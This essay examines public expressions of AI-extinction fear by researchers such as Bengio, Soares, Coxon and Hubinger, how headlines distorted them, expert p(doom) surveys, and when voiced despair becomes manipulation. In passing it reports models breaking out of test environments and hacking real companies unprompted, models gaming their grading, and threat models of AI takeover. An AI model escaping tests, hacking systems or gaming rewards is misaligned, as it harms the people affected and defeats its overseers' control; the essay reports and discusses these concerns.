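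The two accounts conflict on whether he used the word, but less on what he meant. People often say "you could say" to half accept a description, sometimes one that an interviewer has just offered them, and his next sentence was about carrying on. The headline kept "lost," left out the hedge and his resolve, and applied the feeling to his life's work as a whole. Bengio says he was describing something narrower, a change of mind about whether his research, in its current direction, still matched his values.

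He writes in his essay that in 2019 he read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book about keeping control of advanced AI. He understood the argument intellectually but did not digest what it meant for his own career, and he went on "looking the other way." After ChatGPT appeared, he first looked for its failures, then grew more impressed over a month or two. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, but by the time he wrote the essay, he put it at 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

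Bengio's essay is more emotional than the BBC's article. He writes that it is painful for researchers to face the idea that they may have contributed to something very destructive, and that they will be tempted to take comfort in reassuring arguments instead. He also writes that he thinks a lot about his 20-month-old grandson, and that some days he wishes he could put the subject aside and be as he was before 2023.

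This comes close to anticipatory grief, but Bengio rejects the certainty that people often hear in it. He says he doesn't assume to know how any of this will play out, and he criticizes both people who express "certainty of upcoming doom" and those who ridicule the risk as science fiction. He cites the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi in 1939. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought the conservative thing was to play it down. Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio agrees with Szilard about taking precautions but remains cautious in his claims, a position someone could hold whether they put the risk at 10% or 90%.

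### Soares and his retirement account

Matteo Wong opened his August 2025 *Atlantic* article, "The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier," by reporting that Nate Soares, MIRI's president, puts no money into his 401(k), the standard American retirement account. "I just don't expect the world to be around," Soares said.

He said what he expects without calling it certain, though his published odds of above 95% come close. His choice follows fairly simply from those odds, because money he saves for old age is useful to him only if he reaches it, and he gives that at most one chance in twenty. Someone who puts the risk at 10% still has about nine-tenths of the usual reason to save, and so has no cause to copy him.

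Wong also found that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, neglects his retirement savings for a partly different reason. Hendrycks expected everything to be fully automated by the time he could draw on any retirement funds, "if we're around." He seems to expect mostly that money will matter much less, though his remark leaves room for extinction.

Soares's remark is the bleakest in this section after the Bankless interview, partly because it is so plain. It is weaker evidence of despair than it seems, because he still campaigns for a worldwide ban.

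### Coxon resigns

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He expected AI developers to have "superhuman systems that can hack anything" soon (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, 2026).

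According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon gave the end of the decade as the date by which AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all." This sentence was the most widely shared, and it gave no probability. He added that many executives and senior researchers use sensible-sounding phrases with the press and express fear in private.

His complaint was also more specific than most summaries of it. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on the people who do it, but didn't call it fake. They can see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop.

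Coxon did propose remedies. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, quotes him as saying that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities." He also appealed to his former colleagues, asking lab researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). "It's happening anyway" is nearly the same excuse Hinton gave in 2023. Coxon was asking people to stop accepting it, so he was arguing against fatalism, at least among the people who build AI.

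The next day he told an interviewer that "the word doom is kind of silly." In that interview, reported in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared it would come under pressure to cut corners later. He said he had been there four months. He left two months before his shares would have vested, and he cited this to answer the charge that such warnings are marketing. He still owned shares in OpenAI.

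Coxon could also be dramatic, telling CBS News in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* that the development of AI doesn't look that different from *The Terminator*. But he never said extinction was inevitable. He doesn't mourn anyone in the thread, where he expresses alarm and makes an accusation and a demand.

### Hubinger agrees

Resigning researchers had said similar things before, but this time senior people still at Anthropic agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" In the same post, he put the chance at over 10% within the next decade. He believed the company was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

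The exclamation mark is odd in such a sentence, and it is almost the only sign of emotion in the post. Hubinger sounds as if he is confirming a fact he has known for years and is a little surprised that others doubt it. He expresses no grief and doesn't say whether the outcome can be avoided, only that the people working on the problem have no plan yet.

Hubinger's estimate also covers a longer period than Coxon's. It runs to 2036, while Coxon's "end of the decade" was a little over three or four years away, depending on how one counts decades. Hubinger was endorsing the claim that AI developers believe AI could kill everyone, not giving odds on Coxon's date.

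Coxon's colleague Joe Benton called the account "broadly accurate." Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic and said he was speaking only for himself, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes," possibly in the next few years. He said that more senior employees were generally more worried, and that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods to "nudge" them toward better behavior. He also pointed to recent incidents, which readers can check for themselves, in which models from several developers had broken out of test environments and hacked into real companies, unprompted.

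Researchers had given estimates like Hubinger's before. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer was 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. This time the estimate came from the person in charge of the problem at a leading company, and his audience had just learned that a colleague had resigned over it.

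### Amodei's answer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered within the week with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September. He writes that "we must slow the pace" at which developers improve their models' capabilities, so that work on the risks can keep up. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reports that he believes even an extra year or two spent on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong." On 13 September he told CNN, according to paddo, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In an interview that CBS News carried the same day, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said the industry had lied about the risks for too long.

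Amodei writes in his essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He offers both as reasons to build AI. He is thinking of people who died because a technology came too late, while people who warn about AI usually grieve for those it might kill. This helps explain why he shares much of Coxon's fear but does not want to stop building AI.

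This agreement meant very little to paddo. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban, while Amodei writes in his essay that pacing doesn't mean halting model training or technical progress. In paddo's reading, Amodei accepted the diagnosis and then restated the argument Coxon had resigned over, that it is better for a careful company to do the dangerous thing itself. That describes their disagreement fairly, but both men also differ greatly from someone who thinks that nothing would help. In the terms used earlier, both believe that the risk with a firm response, *a*, is well below the risk without one, *b*, but they disagree about which response would reduce the risk.

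In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls people who imagined that building AI was "like rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He calls this view fundamentally wrong because the risk depends on what developers and societies choose to do.

### How far the posts went

Coxon's first post drew more than 100 million views within days, and paddo counted 169 million views and 790,000 likes by the morning of 13 September. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, over much the same complaint, had drawn about 6 million views. Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 had drawn about 1 million, although Sharma had warned that "the world is in peril." X counts repeat viewings by the same person, and a view may last only a second, so these figures measure exposure better than they measure how many people read the thread.

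Commentators disagree about the reason. The blogger paddo credits the replies, because people inside the companies had met earlier resignations with silence but agreed with this one. Lichtenberg credits the timing. Americans had turned against data centers in February and March 2026, and by September 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building them rapidly was not a good thing. Interconnects, an AI researcher's newsletter, says that "fear sells" and that a year of startling AI news had made the public more receptive. Fear alone can't explain it, since Sharma's warning was frightening too. The agreement from colleagues and the public's readiness came at the same time, so nobody can separate their effects afterward.

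Some planning helped the thread spread. *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive with Coxon's words 18 minutes before the thread went up, and several AI policy accounts shared it within 15 minutes. Interconnects describes this as normal practice for someone leaving with a message. Its author thinks Coxon was sincere and had no idea the thread would spread as it did.

Lichtenberg also cautions against what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, whatever the evidence. A cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one, so Coxon's reach makes him neither more nor less credible than Sharma.

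Interconnects argues that the episode was bad for the field. It describes the chance of complete extinction as too low to be worth discussing but treats cyberattacks on infrastructure and biological risks as serious, and it raises the concern that little room remained for people with that view. It also objects to turning today's uncertainty about how AI works into certainty that nobody will ever understand it, which it calls "a form of giving up." That objection would apply to Yudkowsky's claim that nobody was going to solve alignment, but not to Hubinger, who wrote "not yet."

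Forlini (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, complained that Coxon's thread was one more post that left the public anxious and unsure what to do next. Coxon had said what AI researchers should do and what kind of ban might help. But most people who saw the thread don't work at an AI company and can't impose a ban, so for them the complaint is reasonable. They could easily finish the thread afraid and with no sense that they can do anything about the threat.

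### The Hinton Lectures

Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton gave further warnings at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, which Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that people don't know how to control it.

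"High risk" does not specify a probability, and a takeover is not the same as extinction. Christiano described the steps between them in a September statement quoted by Axios. If developers built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected people to "permanently lose control of it," but he said only that "most people could die" if that happened. He wrote this the week he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, which suggests that he did not think the outcome was settled.

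Hinton's tone had changed since 2023, when he talked about his own part in creating the technology. In his reported remarks in Toronto, he talked about a problem that everyone now has and expressed no regret.

### How "could" became "will"

Of these statements, only the Bankless interview clearly amounts to despair, though Yudkowsky offered afterward to return and answer listeners' questions. Soares expects extinction but campaigns to prevent it. Hinton and Bengio expressed regret in 2023, and Bengio also expressed something close to grief. Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Christiano raised an alarm, as Hinton did in 2026. Amodei raised a milder one and attached a proposal.

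Readers who saw only the headlines would have formed a darker picture of these researchers. The BBC's treatment of Bengio is the best-documented case because he responded to it, but there were several more in September 2026. Mediaite ran Durante (2026), *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Burns It All Down as He Quits*, under a headline that attributed words to Coxon that he hadn't said. The Week's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) had an accurate headline, but its summary was less accurate. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, reproduced Hubinger's post in full under a title that changed its meaning. Even Stanciuc, who was careful about what Coxon had and hadn't claimed, restated one of Hubinger's phrases in stronger terms.

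| What the speaker said | How others retold it | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon: AI "could kill us all" by the end of the decade | Durante: AI "will kill us all" within a decade | A possibility became a certainty, and the deadline moved back by years |
| Coxon: companies are racing to "self-improving superintelligence" | The Week: the race is "accelerating towards human extinction" | The feared result replaced the technology |
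| Hubinger: over 10% within the next decade | Newport: Anthropic "threatened to kill billions" | A forecast became a threat |
| Hubinger: "not clearly on track" to a plan | Stanciuc: "not on a path to finding one" | A doubt became a denial |

Durante's change from "could" to "will" matters most. Coxon's demands make sense if AI could kill everyone, because people can try to prevent it. If AI will kill everyone, the demands are pointless, and a reader who believes the headline has reason for a despair that Coxon never expressed. The mistake also removed the AI developers to whom Coxon had attributed the belief, so their fears appeared as his own prediction.

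Newport's title describes the post unfairly, but it captures something a neutral paraphrase would miss. Hubinger works for a company that builds the systems he is worried about, whereas a weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of a hurricane isn't making the hurricane. People who hear Hubinger's estimate reasonably want to know why the company keeps building these systems, and some will hear a threat.

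The headline on Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* kept Hubinger's number and time span and was still three words shorter than Mediaite's, so lack of space doesn't explain the lost qualifications.

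## Is public despair honest testimony?

Speakers can misreport their own views, just as a headline writer misreports someone else's by turning "could" into "will". Testimony is telling others what one believes and offering one's word as a reason to believe it, so anyone who testifies that AI will probably kill everybody is asking hearers to rely on her. She owes them a claim she believes, stated with the confidence she actually has. If the claim is only her own judgment, she should make that clear so they don't mistake it for something researchers have established.

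A speaker can meet some of these conditions and fail others. A man who privately puts the risk at 20% but tells audiences 80%, because he thinks a 20% risk moves nobody, believes in the danger but lies about its size. A woman who puts the risk at 95% and announces that AI is going to kill us all conveys her confidence fairly well, but her audience can't tell whether she has a proof or an opinion. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that people should assert only what they know. People allow more latitude for ordinary predictions, since nobody supposes that a fan who says her team will win on Sunday knows the result. But when a scientist makes a flat prediction about her own field, people may reasonably suspect that she does know.

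In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) criticized Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, for predicting that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years. Klainerman called this as irresponsible as predicting that AI will soon kill us all, and complained that Tsimerman spoke with full confidence and the authority of a new medal. A Fields Medal is excellent evidence of mathematical ability but much weaker evidence of an ability to forecast AI. Klainerman's expertise in mathematics is similarly weak evidence for his own forecast that humans will keep making the major advances in AI design for the foreseeable future, though he words it as something he expects.

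Paul Christiano was more careful in September 2026. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." This wording makes clear that he was not claiming certainty, but "meaningful" could mean 3% or 40%, so hearers can't tell how worried he is. Evan Hubinger's "over 10%" is more informative, although it gives only a lower limit.

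### What grief adds

Visible grief is evidence that a speaker means what she says, since most people find it hard to cry on demand and few would want to break down in front of strangers over something they had made up. But her grief is poor evidence of how likely she thinks the loss is. A parent might weep over a one-in-ten chance of losing a child, so a listener can't tell from tears alone that the speaker privately puts the chance of extinction at 90%.

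Tears also don't make the forecast more likely to be true. William Miller's followers, who expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, were clearly sincere. Some left their crops unharvested that autumn, and many wept when the day passed and Christ had not appeared. Listeners have good reason to accept testimony when the speaker is both sincere and reliable on the subject, and an astrologer can be as sincere as a meteorologist without being as reliable about the weather.

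It is very hard to establish how reliable such testimony is. Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often their judgments prove right, and nobody has, or could build, a record of correct extinction forecasts. It is worth checking a speaker's earlier predictions about AI, but someone who correctly predicted how fast the technology would improve may still be wrong about whether it will kill people.

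Judging sincerity by tears would also be unfair to reserved people. Hubinger used an exclamation mark when writing about the possible death of all humans, and Yudkowsky says he greatly dislikes drama. Neither is a sign of insincerity.

### The charge that doom sells

Some critics think extinction warnings work as advertising. Richard Seymour argues this in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), borrowing the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, meaning criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. On this view, if a machine could end the human race, investors will conclude that it is important enough to deserve a huge share of society's money. The danger even becomes a reason to build the machine, because if conscientious companies hold back, worse ones will build it first.

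Seymour writes that he doesn't doubt the good faith of Jacob Coxon or Hubinger, but he thinks their theory is wrong. In his view, a language model has no goals of its own. It only has regular behavior that researchers find convenient to describe in terms of goals, and people who tell the extinction story slip into treating that description as a cause. If he is right, the warning is false, but the people giving it may still be honest.

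In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (*Prospect*, November 2026), the science writer Philip Ball blames the industry for imposing the story on everyone else. He says the technology companies have cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations most people can't understand, and that the companies now seem to believe it themselves. He is also dismayed that journalists hardly questioned where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, because they assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. That is a fair complaint about reliability, since someone can be very good at training a model and have no special knowledge of what governments will do about it.

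In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) focuses more on power than on sales. He says that technology's "prophets" present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it.

Other people alleged plain dishonesty. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke lists some of the motives people attributed to Coxon and his colleagues: campaigning for regulation, promoting themselves, and raising the price of AI stocks. He replies that AI researchers have been writing about the danger since the mid-2000s, and that Yudkowsky had published papers on it by 2008. Goedecke finds the extinction scenarios too silly to believe, so he isn't defending his own side. He thinks people who have spelled out the same belief for more than two decades deserve to be treated as sincere.

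The dates support him. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, which reports a poll of experts carried out in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016) described concern "in some quarters" about superintelligent AI and its risks. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic later, and Seymour himself notes that fear of this kind was part of the justification for founding OpenAI. The belief came first and some of the companies grew out of it, so their marketing departments could not have invented it. A belief that began honestly can still spread because it has become profitable.

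Costly acts are better evidence about particular people. An act is evidence of sincerity to the extent that a sincere person is more likely to do it than a pretender. If a sincere person is ten times as likely to give up a large sum, seeing someone do so multiplies the odds that he is sincere by ten. Coxon gave up unvested shares, and Nate Soares says he doesn't save for retirement. A desire for publicity could explain Coxon's choice, but it is hard to see what Soares would gain by having no retirement savings. These acts are weaker evidence of how high each man thinks the risk is. Coxon's choice makes as much sense if he puts the risk at 10% as if he puts it at 90%, since either would be a good reason to leave a company one thinks is gambling with people's lives.

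Signing a statement takes much less sacrifice than resigning, so it is a much weaker signal of sincerity. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and both companies kept building AI. Hsiao (2026) reports in *AI researchers urge international safeguards* that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier development. That request would be odd as marketing, but a rule that binds every company doesn't put a signatory's own employer at a disadvantage.

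Goedecke gives the usual answers to people who think that anyone who really believed in the danger would stop building AI. An AI able to end humanity might also be able to save it, and if somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, a person may feel obliged to build a safer one first. These answers may be self-serving, but someone who acts on them can still be sincerely afraid.

A speaker's proposed remedy also helps in judging the charge. A warning that ends with a call to fund the careful company would suit a sales pitch, but a call for a ban everywhere would put that company out of the frontier business too. Yudkowsky and Soares demand a ban and have no frontier model to sell, so the charge fits them badly. It fits executives best. Seymour could still answer that investors may hear only how powerful the product is, whatever the speaker wanted. A reader can also distrust the companies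 and take the danger seriously. In *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), published in Jacobin eight days before Seymour's article appeared there, Garrison Lovely describes AI as posing existential risks and wants to constrain the industry's power.

Neither side can prove its case about the executives. To show that they warn because it sells, a critic would need evidence such as internal documents, or a company that stopped warning once its warnings began to lose it money. A defender would need access to their thoughts to show that self-interest has not shaped their beliefs. Self-interest may also push the risk estimates of people who work at AI companies both up and down. An employee has an interest in believing that the risk is high enough to make her work important and low enough to let her keep doing it, so she might settle on 15% and believe it completely.

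### How sure are other people?

Sincere speakers can still be far more confident than their evidence justifies. One check is to compare the odds Arc reported (99.5% for Yudkowsky and above 95% for Soares) with other experts' estimates.

In February 2026, before attending a private meeting on existential risk, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. They agreed to let the organizers publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%. Nine people said 70% or more, and nobody went above 95%.

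In the latest large survey with published extinction estimates, machine-learning researchers gave much lower figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed two years earlier. Each respondent got one of several versions of a question about extinction. The paper also cites a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues, who asked a narrower question of specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events.

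| Who answered, and when | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 5% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with no cause specified | 25% |
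| 15 existential-risk specialists, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 4.75% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

*How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) points out that a median of 5% means the researcher in the middle puts the risk at 5%, not that 5% of researchers expect catastrophe. The mean for the same question is higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher answers. On a related question about "extremely bad" outcomes, the share of researchers who put the chance at 50% or more rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022.

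Wording explains part of the gap between the groups. The organizers of the 2026 meeting did not mention AI in their question, so respondents could count nuclear war or a pandemic, and each person's answer is an upper limit on their estimate of the risk from AI. The word "disempowerment" also affects the answers. One of the 59 put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose control of their future, which might not be a bad future. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that people use "doom" for all of these outcomes. A speaker who quotes the 25% as the safety leaders' estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone is therefore misquoting them.

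The results also depend on who is asked. Someone who thinks AI poses little danger is unlikely to make a career of preventing it or to be invited to such a meeting. Critics of the survey added that the guests came largely from one like-minded group, so it may also have missed some of the most pessimistic people. Self-selection can raise the numbers further. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer between 40% and 60% before the speakers began, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

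Machine-learning researchers have a different weakness. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts, though highly skilled, have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. They might worry more if they knew the arguments better. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defending its own 2023 survey offers some evidence against this. Respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk estimate of 5%, the same as everyone else.

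That result also helps answer the suspicion that worried people were more likely to take the survey. Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, but the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and mentioned no risks, and about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions encouraged baseless speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. AI Impacts grants that the forecasts are only rough estimates and says they are useful mainly for disproving the old assurance that nobody in AI is worried.

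These estimates are rough, and the researchers' answers show that they didn't have precise probabilities in their heads. Extinction through losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be likelier than extinction from AI in general. Yet the researchers asked about the narrower case gave a higher median probability. Estimates of when human-level AI will arrive also depended on how Grace and colleagues asked. Researchers who were given a probability and asked for a year put the even-odds date 17 years away, while those who were given a year and asked for a probability put it 34 years away.

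The survey is also three years old, and AI has changed a lot since then. AI Impacts ran it again in 2024 but had not published the results when it wrote its defense. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of AI researchers in a newer survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The questions differ, and neither measures p(doom), but researchers may well be more worried now.

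All of these groups' estimates are far below Yudkowsky's, and percentages understate the gap. In odds, 5% is 1 to 19, 25% is 1 to 3, and 99.5% is 199 to 1. Moving from the typical researcher's estimate to the typical safety leader's would take evidence about six times as likely to turn up if doom is coming as if it isn't. Moving from there to Yudkowsky's would take further evidence about 600 times as likely. In log odds, the second step is more than three times as long as the first (9.2 bits against 2.7). Even moving from the safety leader's estimate to Soares's 95% would take evidence 57 times as likely. The comparison is loose because the groups answered different questions, but no plausible correction for wording would close the gap.

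Yudkowsky may still be right, since small minorities sometimes are, and he has thought about the subject for longer than almost anyone else. But his minority position affects what he can honestly leave out. His 99.5% may accurately reflect what he believes, but a lay audience will take it for the field's verdict unless the speaker adds a sentence saying that most AI safety specialists are far less sure. Someone who puts the risk at 10% or 25% has less to explain, though she should still say whether she means extinction or something broader.

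### When a forecast justifies despair

Whether a speaker ought to despair over her forecast is a separate question from whether she stated it honestly. Philosophers have mostly approached the question of despair through climate change. In *Climate Change: Against Despair* (2014), Catriona McKinnon treated despair as a loss of hope and examined two judgments that lead people to it: that cutting one's own emissions achieves nothing, and that one is unable to make a difference to climate change. She argued that neither judgment is sound, and added that hope helps people act effectively.

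Despair seems justifiable even when a good outcome is possible. A patient whose doctors give her one chance in 10,000 of recovering makes no mistake if she stops hoping to recover. If despair were justified only when a good outcome was impossible, almost no forecast about AI would justify it, since even Yudkowsky's 99.5% leaves one chance in 200.

The usefulness of hope doesn't settle the matter either. In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguished whether an emotion fits its object from whether it is good to feel. Laughing at a cruel joke may be wrong even if the joke is funny. Similarly, despair may be an accurate response to a situation even if it is harmful or helps bring about the expected outcome. On this view, despair fits when something a person values really is out of reach, or so nearly out of reach that hoping for it would misrepresent her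 chances. The theory sets no threshold for "nearly", and reasonable people will draw the line in different places.

A 25% risk of catastrophe does not put survival out of reach, since survival is three times as likely. Fear would be fitting given what is at stake, and anticipatory grief might be too. Many AI researchers are optimistic but also see a risk of disaster. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones.

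At 95% the answer is less clear. A one-in-twenty chance of survival is low enough for some people to stop expecting it and let its loss shape their feelings, and high enough for others to hope, and neither group is mistaken about the odds. But the number alone doesn't justify giving up on the effort, because people with the same p(doom) can disagree about how much a firm response from governments would help. Someone might reach 95% because she thinks the risk is 99% without a firm response and 10% with one, and gives the response about one chance in 22. For her, every percentage point that campaigners add to the chance of a response lowers the risk by almost nine-tenths of a point, which is a strong reason to campaign. Someone else might reach 95% because he thinks a response would lower the risk only from 95% to 94%, which gives him a reason to think that political effort is nearly pointless.

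People can believe their own efforts are useless whatever risk they forecast. A nurse in Ohio who puts the risk at 10% may feel sure that nothing she does will change it. If she is right, it makes sense for her to despair of making a difference herself, but not of survival, which she thinks is nine times as likely as extinction. Other people may still act effectively. She may also be confusing an effect too small to notice with no effect at all, as people easily do with carbon emissions. Suppose the risk is much higher than she thinks, that a firm response would cut it by 80 percentage points, and that a year of her evenings would raise the chance of such a response by one in a million. Among eight billion people, that would save 6,400 lives on average. The one in a million is invented, and clumsy campaigning could do harm, so the calculation doesn't show that she should spend her evenings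 this way. But to call her efforts useless, she would have to know that the true figure is close to zero, and she probably knows only that nobody has told her anything useful to do.

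## When does voiced despair become emotional pressure?

Voiced despair becomes emotional pressure when a speaker uses it to move people in a way that their reasons alone would not support. She can do this even while describing her despair truthfully. For example, a campaign organizer might sincerely believe that everyone is going to die, and cry whenever a volunteer asks for August off. The volunteers who stay may be staying because of her tears.

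Philosophers disagree about how manipulation differs from ordinary persuasion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most accounts treat it as influence that bypasses reason, a form of trickery, or a form of pressure.

If manipulation means bypassing reason, a lament looks suspect, because sobbing isn't an argument. But a photograph of a smoker's lung isn't an argument either, and few people think such pictures manipulate smokers, even smokers who already know the facts. Some philosophers therefore count only hidden influence as manipulation. That definition would include a speaker who plays sad music under her forecast too softly for anyone to notice, but it would miss guilt trips, which people usually notice.

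Robert Noggle's trickery account, set out in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), holds that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions depart from what the manipulator himself thinks they should be. Someone who describes starving children vividly so that a listener will feel as sad as the speaker thinks the facts deserve isn't manipulating the listener. By the same reasoning, a researcher who thinks extinction is likely and wants her audience to grieve over it isn't manipulating them, even if she is wrong about AI. She would be manipulating them if she thought the risk was 5% but tried to make them grieve as if it were 90%.

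Noggle thought a sincere speaker could still do wrong by being pushy or cruel, or by refusing to let people reject her advice. His test also depends on what she privately believes, which strangers can rarely find out, so he thought it better suited to examining one's own conscience than to blaming other people.

Anne Barnhill pays more attention to the listener. According to Harrison's *Manipulation* (2015), she counts influence as manipulative when it works through someone's beliefs, desires or emotions in ways that typically don't serve that person's interests. She leaves open whether the manipulator must intend it. She thinks it matters whether people can control the emotion. A man whose wife recently died may be unable to think calmly about a eulogy for the human race. A speaker who singles him out for that reason exploits him, even if the eulogy is sincere.

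Marcia Baron, whose essay Harrison also reviews, thinks a person can manipulate others without consciously intending to, if she wants to influence them and is reckless about how she does it. That seems right for grief. Few people plan to cry, but someone who has noticed that audiences stop objecting when she cries, and who keeps bringing up her children just before a vote, can't excuse herself by saying that the tears are real.

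Accounts of manipulation as pressure fit the organizer best. Noggle has since tried to unite pressure with trickery by arguing that both cause people to make mistakes, and that the mistake under pressure is to act against one's better judgment. A volunteer who thinks she should take August off, but stays to stop the crying, makes that mistake. Philosophers haven't agreed on a definition of manipulation, and Barnhill has suggested that in practice it matters more to identify what makes people suspect it in a particular case.

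### How grief presses on a listener

People often catch moods from one another. *Lying Because We Care* (Lupoli, Jampol and Oveis, 2017) distinguishes this contagion from compassion, which moves people to relieve someone else's suffering. A listener who catches an expert's dread may not be able to tell it from dread he reasoned his way to, and may then count his own fear, along with the expert's, as evidence for the warning. Not everyone catches the speaker's mood. Yudkowsky's forecast on Bankless badly shook one host and left the other mostly unmoved.

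Compassion makes it harder to argue. Lupoli and colleagues asked people to grade a badly written essay in private and then give feedback to its writer. Participants who had been led to feel compassion for the writer inflated their feedback more, partly because they wanted to prevent emotional harm. Grading an essay differs greatly from discussing extinction, but people listening to a distressed speaker may feel a similar reluctance. A student who thinks a weeping speaker has misread a graph may keep quiet, or tell her that she made some good points. Because the rest of the audience hears no objection, they may conclude that there is none.

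Listeners may also feel guilty for not sharing the grief. One LessWrong reader worried about not "freaking out enough" about AI, reasoning that anyone who truly believed in the danger would feel more. As a test, the reader tried picturing doom and felt something closer to calm sadness than panic.

People judge one another by their emotional reactions. *The Stranger Effect* reports an experiment in which participants saw people who seemed to be reacting to emotional pictures. Participants judged those with flat or mismatched expressions more harshly, wanted more distance from them and assumed they had different moral values. So someone who doesn't cry when everyone around him is crying has some reason to fear that others will think him callous, though he may be calm only because he puts the risk of extinction at 1%. A speaker who tells him that anyone who isn't crying hasn't understood is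 treating a disagreement about probability as a character flaw.

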